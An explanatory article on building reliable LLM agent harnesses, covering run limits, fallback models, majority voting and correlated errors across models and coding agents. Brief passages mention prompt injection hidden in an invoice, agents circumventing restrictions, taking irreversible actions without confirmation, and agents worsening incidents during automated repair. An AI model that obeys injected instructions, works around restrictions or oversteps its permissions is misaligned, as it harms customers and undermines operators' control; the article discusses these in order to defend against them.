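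A limit on repeated actions can catch a loop much earlier. The harness could stop a run when the agent makes the same tool call three times and gets the same result. This rule would need an exception for legitimate waiting, such as checking whether a bank transfer has arrived, and it would miss an agent that rewords a failing search each time. *Sentry* (2026) uses a language model for such cases, which reads the agent's recent steps and looks for repetition, stalling or stopping at the wrong time. This covers more than an exact comparison, but the monitoring model can be wrong, so the fixed limits should stay in place.

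### Why the model should not enforce its own limits

A model receives an instruction such as "never charge more than $1,000" in the same input as the text of the invoice. If it overlooks the instruction, or follows a contrary one that an attacker has hidden in the invoice, the charge goes through. A limit in the harness or the payment account applies whatever the model writes. The length of a run also needs a limit outside the model. Hou and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a model to stop requesting tools, because it may never produce the output that should end the loop.

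*CAX-Agent* (2026) describes a harness for agents that write engineering simulation scripts. When a simulation fails, the model proposes a repair, but the harness limits the number of repairs. One configuration allows an initial attempt and three retries, and doesn't let the model give up before using them all.

Permissions should be enforced outside the model for the same reason. An agent that only reads invoices should have credentials that do not allow payments. Agents sometimes work around a restriction instead of stopping, a pattern that *AgentAbstain* (2026) calls "constraint circumvention".

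### Switching to a fallback model

When a breaker blocks the usual model, the harness can send the work to a fallback model, a second model that takes over when the first is unavailable or rejected. Suppose the first model's provider goes down at step 5 of the invoice run, after the payment service has charged the customer $480 but before the model has written the email. The switch should go as follows:

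1. The harness confirms that the call has failed or that the breaker is open.
2. It chooses a model that supports the necessary tools and can read a conversation of this length.
3. It translates the saved conversation and tool descriptions into the second provider's format.
4. It sends the request, along with any limits that still apply.
5. It runs the usual acceptance test on the reply.
6. It records which model wrote the reply and continues the run.

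The third and fourth steps require more than the latest message:

| State to transfer | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Instructions and tool descriptions | The second model does not know the firm's rules or what it can do |
| The whole conversation, with tool results | It may ask to charge the customer again |
| Unfinished tool calls and their idempotency keys | A repeated request may take effect twice |
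| The steps, money and time remaining | The run gets a fresh allowance with each switch |

*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested whether a fallback model could continue a conversation after the first provider failed. In each of 150 short conversations written for the test, the user's first message contained a fact, such as a preference for Thai food, and the last asked for it. The first provider failed at that last question, so the fallback model had to answer. Over five runs, the fallback model never recalled the fact when it received only the question. When it received the whole conversation, it recalled the fact in 744 of 750 cases and left out a detail, such as the day in a date, in the other six.

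The score of zero was inevitable because the question could not be answered without the conversation history. The score doesn't show that gateways commonly lose that history. In the format the researchers used, each request contains the whole conversation, and they describe the gateway LiteLLM as forwarding the identical request to the next provider. The history is at risk when a provider or gateway stores it and the requests don't include it.

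Storing it in a gateway caused trouble in the researchers' own software. An early version kept all the histories in one shared store. With five conversations at a time it worked almost perfectly, but with 100, the second model recalled the right fact only about 28% of the time, because it was receiving pieces of other people's conversations. Every request returned status 200. This is the other silent failure in their catalogue. (Switching 100 conversations at once also set off a retry storm at a provider with a low rate limit.)

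The 744 successes are good evidence that a second model can read a forwarded conversation, but they provide little evidence about agents. The test used GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and involved no tools or unfinished plans. The researchers also work for a company that makes a gateway.

### Whether the second model is a substitute

A mirror disc can replace the original because both hold the same data, but a fallback model may, for several reasons, be unable to do the original model's job from the same input.

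The second model may respond differently to the same prompt. If the firm refined its instructions by testing them on the first model, "process the invoice" may reliably produce a charge from the first model but a request for approval from the second. The second model may also not support a tool format that the first one used, or the translation between formats may contain a bug like the one that merged two tool calls.

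If the fallback is a weaker model, more of the answers that pass the same acceptance test may be wrong. In the earlier invoice example, 2.3% of the accepted amounts were wrong. If the fallback makes twice as many errors and the test works equally well, that figure rises to 5%. The fallback may also share some of the first model's mistakes, in which case switching to it after a rejected answer helps less.

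Switching models partway through a plan adds another difficulty, because the fallback has to continue from decisions it did not make. The transcript may show that the first model skipped a tax lookup but not why. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) studied coding agents that switched to a more or less capable model partway through a task, and found that the value of continuing the earlier work depended on the direction of the switch. An outage can involve switches in both directions, first to the fallback and then back. When the first model recovers, the firm should probably use it for new invoices and let the fallback finish the ones it has.

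Even a well-chosen fallback may fail because nobody has used it recently. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why Amazon almost never relies on fallbacks in conventional software. Around 2001, Amazon's website showed shipping times from a cache and queried the database directly if the cache failed. This worked for months. Then the caches all failed at about the same time, and the direct queries locked up the database. The whole website went down and Amazon's warehouses stopped worldwide. Without the fallback, the cache failure would only have hidden the shipping times.

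AWS recommends running both paths continuously in production if a fallback is essential. The billing firm could send 5% of its invoices to the second model every day. It would then know that model's usual failure rate, which it needs to set the model's breaker, and would find a broken tool format before an outage.

### When to stop or hand over

Instead of switching to a weaker fallback model, a system can hold the work until the main model is available again. If invoices are due in 30 days, an hour's delay costs the firm almost nothing, while switching to the fallback in the example would add about 27 wrong amounts per 1,000 accepted, so the firm should queue the invoices. A customer asking when a technician will arrive needs an answer now, and an answer from a slightly worse model is probably better than no answer.

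The same choice arises with tools. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a harness that stores the possible routes through its tools as a graph. If the email service is down, ordinary code finds a route through text messages. The harness calls a model only when no route is left, for example when every payment provider is down and a customer is waiting for a refund.

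This order is sensible for messages, but the harness should not reroute a charge that timed out until it has confirmed whether the charge went through. When no route is left, the model may suggest a lesser goal, such as offering store credit instead of a refund, but the firm should decide beforehand which substitutions it will accept.

A person is the better fallback when the outcome is unclear, the action is irreversible or the instruction itself may be wrong. The harness should trigger this handover by fixed rules where it can, because an agent can stop too early or too late. *AgentAbstain* catalogues failures including agents that gave up after one unsuccessful lookup and agents that took irreversible actions without confirmation. The clerk who takes over needs to know which actions went through, which are uncertain and why the run stopped, or they may repeat the charge.

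### Agents as automatic controllers

Some engineers want agents to do this kind of recovery work themselves. Hochstein's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, who has started a company based on it. Tane wants agents to respond first when a production system fails, fix what they can and call a person only for something new.

Hochstein expects this to work in many cases but also to cause strange incidents of its own. Hochstein argues that a controller has to be complex to handle many different situations, and that agents are complex enough to try. But complexity also makes a controller's behaviour hard to predict, and unexpected actions by automatic controllers have contributed to some of the worst accidents, such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Hochstein predicts that agents will one day meet an incident they cannot handle and, instead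 of calling a person, will attempt a repair that makes it worse. The people who step in will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

This is a prediction, and Hochstein does not report an incident that follows the whole pattern. But much simpler automation has already made outages worse, as in the cascade of storage-server failures at Azure. Gray found that operators also cause many failures, so the agent is more fairly compared with an engineer woken at three in the morning. On routine faults, the agent may well do better.

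Hochstein's stronger point is that engineers can't predict an agent as well as they can predict a colleague or a circuit breaker. They have a good idea of what a colleague will try, and they can work out what a circuit breaker will do from its threshold and waiting time. Hochstein expects agents to become harder to predict as models become more capable. Tane's plan also depends on the agent recognising when it can't handle a problem, which is the judgement it is least likely to get right in an unfamiliar incident.

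A firm can still use agents to diagnose faults, where a wrong answer does less damage than a wrong repair, and let them carry out repairs from a short list of reversible ones. The harness should notify a person when an agent first changes the system and block further changes after one or two failed repairs. Fowler recommends that operators be able to trip a breaker by hand. For agents with access to production systems, the manual breaker should be a single switch that removes their permission to change anything, and the agents should not be able to reset it.

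## Majority voting when errors are independent

Switching to a fallback model helps only if the harness detects that the first model has failed. Majority voting doesn't require this detection, because the harness collects several answers every time and uses the most common one. The standard form in hardware is triple modular redundancy, in which three copies of a circuit receive the same input and a voter passes on the output that at least two of them produce. With language models, the harness can send the same prompt to three different models or sample one model three times.

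### The error rate of a three-way vote

Suppose each of three answers is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Assume the worst case, in which all wrong answers match. The vote then fails if exactly two answers are wrong or if all three are. There are three ways to pick the two wrong answers, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three are wrong with probability p³. The vote's error rate is therefore

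3p²(1 − p) + p³.

| One answer is wrong | Vote of three is wrong | Vote of five is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

Majority voting reduces errors when each agent is wrong less than half the time and increases them when each is wrong more than half the time. Adding voters strengthens both effects. If the wrong answers differ from each other, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is the most common.

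A model's average accuracy does not show whether voting will help or hurt on a particular question. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled two small, old models 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered its accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. Accuracy fell by 47 percentage points on one question, but gains of up to 66 points on others outweighed the losses. For Llama-3-8B, voting lowered accuracy on 65.7% of the questions.

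Strong agreement was not a reliable sign of a right answer either. On the questions where each model's samples agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

### How MAKER completed a million steps

Voting works far better when a model is nearly always right. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system called MAKER and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. When asked for the whole solution at once, the leading reasoning models of the time usually failed beyond five or six disks.

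MAKER asks for one move per call. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the reply must give the next move and the new position. No call has to read the history of the game. For each move, the harness does the following:

1. It samples several replies to the same prompt.
2. It discards any reply that is malformed or exceeds 750 tokens, without trying to repair it.
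3. It counts identical answers among the remaining replies.
4. It accepts an answer that leads every other by k votes, and keeps sampling until one does.

Votes are easier to compare when each call covers only a few moves. If a model gets 99% of moves right and each call covers 500, fewer than one reply in 100 will be entirely correct, so the harness would need many samples to find two that match.

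Discarding bad replies also removes some errors that would otherwise recur. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly one in 1,000 for shorter ones, but they were too rare to affect the average error rate much. Meyerson and colleagues also counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been at most one or two such moves. The researchers found many more when they accepted long replies and repaired malformed ones.

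### The effect of k

The chance that the right answer wins has a simple formula. Let p now be the probability that a single reply is right, and again assume that all wrong replies match. Take any sequence of replies that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The original has k more right replies than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every such pair, and one side eventually wins, so the right answer wins with probability

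pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

A perfect run requires the correct answer to win the vote at every step, so the harness raises the probability of success at one step to the power of the number of steps. With p = 0.99, a lead of 3 gives about a 34% chance of a perfect million-step run, and a lead of 4 gives about 99%. For a given chance of success, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

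MAKER used the small model GPT-4.1-mini, required a 3-vote lead to choose each move, and made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This fits the formula, which would give a 99.9% chance of an error-free run if one vote in 1,000 were wrong.

One move needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers published one correct reply and two incorrect ones for it. In both incorrect replies, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and proposed the same illegal move. The two replies gave different resulting positions, so the harness counted them as separate answers. If it had compared only the moves, the illegal move would have received the votes for both answers.

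Now suppose that ten of the million steps are harder, and that on these the model is right only 40% of the time:

| Lead required | All ordinary steps right | One hard step right | All ten hard steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost never | 40% | 1 in 9,500 |
| 3 | 34% | 23% | 1 in 2.6 million |
| 4 | 99% | 16% | 1 in 67 million |
| 5 | 99.99% | 12% | 1 in 2.2 billion |

Raising k from 3 to 4 makes the ordinary steps almost certain to succeed but makes the hard ones more likely to fail. The model's average accuracy is still 98.999%, so a firm that tested it on a random sample of steps would probably not notice the problem.

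### When some steps are hard

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like these in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which a player swaps equal numbers of red and blue checkers along a row. As in MAKER, the prompt contained the strategy and each call made one move. With a lead of 3, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 checkers per side, 16% with 12 and none with 13, although the 13-checker version needs only 195 moves. On most moves o4-mini made almost no errors, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time.

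On the hardest moves, the model usually left out one checker from a long row of identical ones. An acceptance test that counted the checkers would reject these boards before the vote. MAKER's parser included a similar test, which checked that every disk appeared exactly once.

Pushkin and Abbé propose changing the prompt instead. If the single-move replies disagree, the harness asks the model to plan eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one. It then takes a vote among the moves these plans give for the current turn. This solved 100%, 56% and 76% of runs at the three sizes, using roughly four to five times as many tokens as the simple vote.

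Planning from a different starting point can greatly improve accuracy. On its hardest move in one puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when asked directly and every time when its plan began two moves earlier. But the extra planning starts only after votes disagree, so the system accepts a unanimous wrong vote without checking it.

### What the puzzle supplied

The Towers of Hanoi has five features that make this method possible, and most agent work lacks at least some of them:

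| In the Towers of Hanoi | In ordinary agent work |
|---|---|
| The steps are known in advance | Sometimes. The invoice run is routine, but an agent fixing a bug chooses its steps as it goes |
| The prompt contains a strategy that works | Rarely. Deciding what to do is often the hard part |
| Right answers are identical | For amounts and dates, but not for emails or plans |
| The prompt contains the full state | Rarely. A step may depend on something the agent read an hour ago, or on a record that someone has just changed |
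| Extra replies have no side effects | Only until the agent sends a payment or deletes a file |

Meyerson and colleagues began to relax the first two conditions in a test on long multiplication. Some model calls proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. These problems still have a single exact answer, and solving them has no side effects.

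Patel and colleagues applied the approach to financial documents, customer support and contracts. If each answer is wrong 5% of the time and errors are independent, a majority vote of thirteen answers fails about once in a million. They report 3.4 errors per million steps and describe this as a 14,700-fold improvement, which is the ratio of 5% to 3.4 in a million. Measuring so low a rate directly would require checking around a million answers. The independence assumption matters most for rare errors, because a few inputs that mislead every model would cause most of them.

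The need for full state is easy to overlook. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard algorithm that turns text into a 32-character string, through 196 dependent tool calls. One model, the driver, chose each call and carried four large numbers from step to step. When ordinary code did the arithmetic, the driver got the right string in 21 of 34 completed runs with one provider, while another 71 runs never produced a string.

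The researchers then replaced the ordinary code with model calls that used three-way voting. Most failures still came from the driver, whose output was not voted on, and correcting all the arithmetic could not fix a run in which the driver had miscopied a number. MAKER avoided this weakness because each reply included the new position, so the vote covered the state as well as the move.

An agent that hands over a summary instead of the full state may lose some information. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, compared a single agent that worked through a whole ledger with a chain of agents that each handled five transactions and left notes for the next. They measured the attention and handoff effects separately and predicted from these measurements that the chain would do better beyond about 10 transactions. It did better at all three lengths they tested (20, 50 and 100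 transactions). Splitting up a long job can therefore be worthwhile even with imperfect notes, but it may not help with a job as short as invoice 1047.

### Voting on text

*Semantic Voting* (2025) notes that ordinary majority voting works only for answers that can match exactly, as in arithmetic or multiple choice. For free text, such as confirmation emails, the harness has to determine which answers mean the same thing.

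One solution, used in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), is to prompt a model to group equivalent answers, count each group and return an answer from the largest. The voter is then a model call, which can also fail silently. If three answers, each with a 10% error rate, go to a voter that picks the wrong group 2% of the time, the final error rate rises from 2.8% to about 4.7%.

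*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two grouping errors. The model may split answers that mean the same thing, so the right answer can lose its majority. It may also merge answers that differ, such as two emails that are identical except that one confirms $480 and the other $400. The paper cites audits that found about 94% grouping accuracy for short factual questions. Long emails are probably harder to group.

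The billing firm can mostly avoid the problem by having the models vote on the recipient, invoice number and amount, which ordinary code can compare. One model then writes the email, and the harness checks that it contains the agreed details.

### Voting on actions

An agent can also vote on what to do next. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, tested this with agents that use websites. At each step, the harness sampled several proposed actions from gpt-oss-120b, such as clicking a button or typing into a form. A model grouped equivalent proposals, and the harness carried out the most popular one. The share of tasks completed on two benchmarks was:

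| Proposals per step | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

The researchers suspect that votes on Online-Mind2Web split between similar actions with different wording, despite the grouping. The decline could also come from a few steps where the wrong action was more popular, since extra votes would select it more reliably. The Online-Mind2Web figures come from single runs judged by a model, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

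Using another model call to choose among five proposals raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4%. This arbiter sometimes overruled a strong majority, and success was lower on tasks where it did so (35.0% compared with 46.9%), though some of those tasks may have been harder. Lee and colleagues got their best results, 47.9% and 32.0%, by calling the arbiter only when the votes were divided, but they chose the threshold for "divided" using the same tasks.

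The software agent in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) samples 16 candidates at each step and compares their proposed tool calls, ignoring the reasoning before them. While exploring, it favours new actions. Once at least two candidates propose writing to a file, it gives weight to agreement among the candidates. This is sensible because an unnecessary search wastes a little time, while a bad edit affects every later step.

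In all these systems, the agent duplicates only proposals, and the harness carries out one of them. If three billing agents could each charge the card for invoice 1047, the customer might pay three times, for a total of $1,440. A shared idempotency key would prevent the extra charges, but the first request to arrive would take effect even if the other two agents disagreed with it. The voting models should therefore have no access to the payment tool. The harness can collect their proposed charges, compare the customer, currency and amount, and send a single request with its own key.

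Agents can safely duplicate whole actions when each has its own copy of whatever it changes. Three coding agents can edit separate copies of a project, and the harness can test the results and keep one. For a payment, the vote has to finish before the harness sends anything.

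## Correlated errors and N-version programming

The formulas for majority voting assume that the voters err independently. Errors are correlated when they occur on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. If three models misread the same 10% of invoices in the same way, a majority vote is wrong on 10% of invoices, compared with 2.8% if each model misread 10% independently.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models, when they tried to protect systems from design mistakes. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015) cites the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose main and backup guidance units ran the same software and shut down because of the same error.

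N-version programming replaces identical copies with separately written programs. Several teams work from one specification without communicating. The system runs all their programs on every input, and a voter takes the majority output. Chen and Avižienis proposed the method in 1978. Unlike a recovery block, it doesn't need an acceptance test, but paying several teams to write the same program was too expensive for most uses. Coding agents have made extra versions cheap. The billing firm could have three agents each write a program to calculate late fees and run all three on every overdue invoice.

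### Why separately written programs fail together

The argument for N-version programming is short:

1. Each program fails on a small share p of inputs.
2. Teams that don't communicate make unrelated mistakes, so their programs fail independently.
3. Therefore two of three programs rarely fail on the same input. If p is 0.1%, a vote fails about three times in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested the second step in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts that 27 programmers at two universities wrote programs from the same specification without communicating. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs and found that the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometric calculations, caused most of the shared failures.

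Eckhardt and Lee had shown in 1985 how this can happen even when nobody copies anybody. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on input x. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)², and averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

This has the same form as the formula for retries: the variance in difficulty adds to the failures that independence predicts.

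Suppose 1% of inputs are hard:

| Inputs | Share | One program fails | Two programs both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Hard | 1% | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 0.6% | 0.25% |

If failures were independent, both programs would fail on 0.0036% of inputs. They actually fail together about 70 times as often. A vote among three programs would fail on 0.5% of inputs instead of the 0.01% expected under independence, so the firm would pay for three programs and remove a sixth of the failures it would have with one.

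The second step of the argument therefore confuses independent development with independent failure. Teams can work independently and still write programs whose failures are correlated, because the same inputs are hard for all of them. The teams may also have learned from the same textbooks, or have had to guess at the meaning of the same ambiguous sentence in the specification.

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to teams that use different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

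P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be negative. If method A fails only on very long inputs and method B only on very short ones, the two programs never fail together, whereas independent programs sometimes would. Diversity can therefore help only if it changes which inputs are hard. Writing three programs in three languages helps little if all three contain the same misunderstanding of the late-fee policy.

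### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents, which ran 23 models between them. Each combination of agent and model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 attempts. The program checks a set of radar points against 15 geometric conditions to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers kept the 48 programs that passed 200 tests and ran each on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program.

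Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected under independence.

The ratio of 3.7 understates the correlation, partly because one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, is involved in about three-quarters of the expected coincidences. An input also counts the same whether two programs or sixteen fail on it. Among the 13 Pascal programs, the researchers expected about 3 coincidences and found 419. The Python and Rust groups each had 419 too. The researchers' pairwise comparisons imply that 16 of the 21 imperfect programs failed on exactly the same inputs, although different agents had written them in different languages.

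Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains the points. Many programs instead found the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 8, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't. The two circles are identical for many other triangles, so a few tests can easily miss the mistake.

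A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which doesn't make clear which of two methods a program should use to measure an angle. The methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification also requires a comparison that ignores tiny differences, and near the threshold this makes their results differ. Some programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro count as failures only because they used one method and the researchers' reference program used the other.

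### How much voting helped

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote within each group. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs per million, and groups of three failed on 131. This is a useful reduction, but if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average for groups of three would have dropped to about 0.3.

The one very poor program also greatly raises the average for single programs, because it caused more than half of all the failures. The other 47 averaged 173 failures each. Outvoting one bad program is useful, since a firm may not know which of its programs is bad, but it is much easier than correcting a mistake that most of the faulty programs share.

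The researchers also report that 11,844 of the 17,296 groups, or 68%, never failed. Most of these owe their record to the 27 flawless programs. A group with at least two flawless members can't lose a vote, whatever the third does:

| Members of the group | Groups | Never failed |
|---|---|---|
| At least two flawless programs | 10,296 | 10,296 |
| At least two of the 16 with identical failures | 4,400 | 0 |
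| Any other combination | 2,600 | 1,548 |

The last row is the only one where the outcome depended on whether different programs failed on different inputs. Voting produced a perfect record in 1,548 (22%) of the 7,000 groups that lacked a flawless majority. The 68% therefore mostly measures how often the agents wrote a correct program.

Other methods might have worked as well as voting. All 11 Codex programs that passed the initial tests were flawless, so a firm using only Codex would have had no failures to outvote, although it could not have known this beforehand. More testing would also have helped. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, but only a 1.5% chance of passing 10,000. However, unlike voting, these tests require a source of correct answers.

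The experiment used one specification and one program from each combination, so the exact figures could change considerably if it were repeated. The finding that coding agents make the same mistakes as one another is better supported, because it also appears in a much larger set of problems.

### Mixing models, languages and prompts

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated votes among groups of the rest. A group counted as reliable on a problem if its majority passed every remaining test.

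Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. To judge these gains, the researchers calculated how much voting would have helped if the programs had failed independently:

effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members).

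A score of 1 means that voting achieved the whole of the gain expected from independence. Groups of three scored 0.43 and groups of five scored 0.44. The score depended mainly on whether the programs came from different models:

| What the three programs had in common | Score if it was the same | Score if it was mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

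Asking a model for an unconventional solution therefore barely changed where it failed. All twelve models gained more from being grouped with other models than with more samples of their own. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 in groups of three.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs and found that programs that fail different tests may still share a mistake. One problem was to determine whether values on a grid were connected. The 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Comparing failed tests would make these programs look more diverse than they are, and they might all fail on a new set of inputs.

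No combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS scored 0.98 alone, and the strongest mixed pair scored 0.97. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models. Their calculation of independence also treats tests within a category as equally difficult, so some of the shortfall reflects hard tests rather than shared habits of reasoning. Voting cannot correct the errors in either case, because the models fail on the same inputs.

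### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Models that fail on the same question do less damage to a vote if their wrong answers differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often wrong answers match. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time.

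Random choice is a low baseline because question writers try to make some wrong options tempting. Two strangers who both got a question wrong would also pick the same wrong option more than a third of the time. Comparing models with each other is more informative. Models from the same company agreed more on errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One possible reason is that accurate models get the ordinary questions right, so most of their remaining errors are on questions with a particularly tempting wrong answer. If so, better models would make fewer errors, but voting would remove a smaller share of them.

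Shared errors also make models less reliable as judges. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It overrated models from its own company the most. A billing firm that uses one company's models for both the agent and the acceptance test should expect the same problem.

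*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models individually with a vote among them on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while the vote was correct on 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

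The researchers conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together, but this is only part of the explanation. The vote beat the models' average score of about 74.6% by almost ten points. It scored lower than Gemini partly because it weighted all the models equally, including those that scored below 60%. But weak voters can't explain the whole shortfall, since 15 independent voters with the same average accuracy would be right about 98% of the time.

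Some of the shared failures also had nothing to do with how models reason. For example, all 15 models missed a question about a government resolution that the researchers had not given them. Supplying the resolution might have helped, but adding a sixteenth model would not have.

### Effective votes

A single number can summarise how much correlation reduces the value of a panel. Record each vote as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If n votes have the same variance v, and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is

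(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Nine votes with a correlation of 0.4 are worth 9/4.2, or about 2.1 independent votes. Adding more voters soon stops helping, because the result can never exceed 1/r:

| Votes | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 |
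|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding similar models would never raise that above about 2.6.

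The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if the judges' errors were independent. More elaborate ways to combine the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

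All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. However, Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed, so some of these 51 "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

### What effective votes hide

The formula uses only correlations between pairs, and these don't determine how often a whole panel fails. Suppose three models each misread 100 of 1,000 invoices, and every pair misreads 46 in common. The correlation is 0.4 for every pair, so the panel is worth 1.7 votes. The errors could still fall in very different ways:

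| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| All three models wrong | 46 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 138 |
| Exactly one wrong | 162 | 24 |
| All three right | 792 | 838 |
| Vote wrong, if wrong answers match | 46 | 138 |

Voting halves the error rate in pattern A but makes more mistakes than one model alone in pattern B. In pattern B, though, each invoice gets at least one correct answer, so an acceptance test that recognised the right amount could eliminate every error. In pattern A, all three models misread 46 of the invoices, and no method of choosing among their answers could correct those errors.

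Josef Chen generalizes this last point in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026). If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, no system that returns one of the models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. This limit applies to voting, fallback models and any rule for sending each question to the most suitable model. A firm can estimate β by giving all its models the same sample of questions and calculating the share that none gets right.

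The count of shared failures is reliable only if the answer key is correct. In June 2026, Chen reported that 67 models had all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. In September, Chen's project page, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), corrected the figure to zero after an audit found that all 17 were evaluation errors. Sixteen were grading defects, such as a reference answer of "864 inches²" that no response could match, and the other was a truncated answer. A faulty key looks the same as a blind spot shared by all the models, and telling them apart requires reading the questions.

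After the audit, Chen found that at least one of 67 models correctly answered almost every question in several sets of mathematics, science and programming problems. The difficulty for a panel on such questions is knowing which model to trust, so the result is encouraging for a firm with a good acceptance test. But a panel of three models will more often have no right answer than Chen's 67 did.

### What reduces correlation

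Using different models is the easiest remedy, and it helped most in the study by Nogueira and colleagues. A different brand name is a poor guide to how much it will help, though. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

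p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

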